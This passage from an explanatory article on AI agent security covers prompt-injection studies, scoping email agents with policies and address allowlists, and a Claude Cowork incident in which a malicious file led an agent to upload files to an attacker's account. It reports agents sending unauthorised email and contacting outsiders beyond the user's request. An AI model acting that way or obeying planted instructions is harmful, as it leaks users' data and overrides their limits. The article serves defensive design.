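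Training a model to resist prompt injection did not solve the problem either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it trained for this purpose. When the user had asked only for reading tasks and the incoming message falsely claimed authority, Llama sent an unauthorised email in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. The rates were nearly as high when the message made no such claim (49.8% and 85.1%), so false claims of authority account for only a small part of the failures. The models mostly failed to respect the limits of the user's request.

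### Turning a wish into a policy

To switch off email sending while an agent summarises an inbox, a person or system has to work out that "summarise my inbox" means "do not send email". That is easy to infer here but harder for many other requests, and the agent may combine tools in ways that nobody listed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test for a good translation. The user's words and the formal policy should lead to the same decision about every action, in every situation the agent could reach. If the policy permits more than the user meant, harm can get through. If it permits less, the agent cannot finish its work. Nobody can run this test directly, because the user's words are ambiguous. Three problems remain open:

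- **Meaning:** Someone has to define words such as "sensitive" and "trusted" for a particular company's files and websites.
- **Checking:** Researchers need forms of policy, and perhaps of instructions, that are simple enough to compare reliably.
- **Translation:** A program that writes policies should come with a limit on how far they can differ from the instructions, and should be able to revise them as the task develops.

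Existing systems usually use a language model to translate the request and do not validate the result. This is less dangerous than letting a model approve each action, provided that the translating model reads only the user's request, because a stranger's email then can't affect the translation. The model may still misinterpret Petra's request.

People also leave out limits that seem obvious to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for two things. One was an internal task that the user had authorised, and the other was a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. There was no attacker. The share of threads in which the model wrote to the outsider depended strongly on whether the user had said that outside messages needed approval:

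| Model | User stated no limit | User stated the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |

An explicit one-sentence instruction prevented most of the violations, and software could enforce the same instruction in the remaining cases. Both methods require the user to think of the instruction first.

An agent can fill some of the gaps by learning how a user works. In another test, with 300 scenarios, a user gave the agent authority over one kind of task and somebody later asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no earlier examples, and 7.0% after it had seen legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could teach the agent the wrong limits in the same way.

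A precise policy can also omit a necessary limit. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym agent with permissions that specified which booking function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the resource it affects and the conditions under which it is allowed.

Asking the user about unclear cases helps only if the user considers the question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it also saw signs of confirmation fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine.

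### Forty approved addresses

Suppose Petra's assistant can now send email, but her company limits it to 40 approved addresses belonging to colleagues and regular suppliers. The company assumes that the model might try to send anything to anyone, so the mail server checks every recipient, including those copied.

This limits where data can go only if the company also covers other routes, because the assistant could send text to an outsider through a calendar invitation or a request from the web tool. The assistant must also be unable to edit the list, so the company can't use Petra's address book if the assistant can add contacts to it.

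If the company gets all this right, the assistant cannot send Petra's mail directly to a stranger whose address is not on the list. This holds for any model. But a manipulated assistant could still do considerable harm:

| Remaining harm | Why the list permits it | A further limit |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier receives another supplier's prices | Both are approved | Restrict each document to particular recipients |
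| A thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox receives company data | The address has not changed | Keep sensitive documents away from the assistant |
| The accounts department receives a false request, in Petra's name, to change a supplier's bank details | Colleagues are approved | Confirm such changes by telephone |
| Planted instructions reach a colleague's assistant | Colleagues are approved | Treat mail written by an assistant as untrusted |
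| The assistant sends 5,000 messages overnight | The list limits who receives mail, not how much | Set a daily maximum |
| Petra reads a false delivery date | Nothing leaves the mailbox | Show her the original message |

Anthropic encountered a similar problem in Claude Cowork. The network rules let the agent contact Anthropic's own service, which it needed in order to work. A malicious file in a user's folder led the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service, and the rules allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now regards approving a destination as granting access to every function available there, and its fix allows only requests that carry the session's own credential.

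Petra's company should examine its 40 addresses in the same way. One of them might be a mailing list with outside members, or a support desk that publishes the questions it receives. Sending company data to either could expose it to strangers without breaking the rule.

If the assistant can send at most 20 emails a day, with one document in each, an attacker who manipulates it could leak at most 20 documents a day by email. The company can probably estimate the cost of leaking 20 ordinary invoices. If one of the documents could be a merger plan, the limit is little help in estimating the possible loss, and the company would do better to store the plan where the assistant cannot read it.
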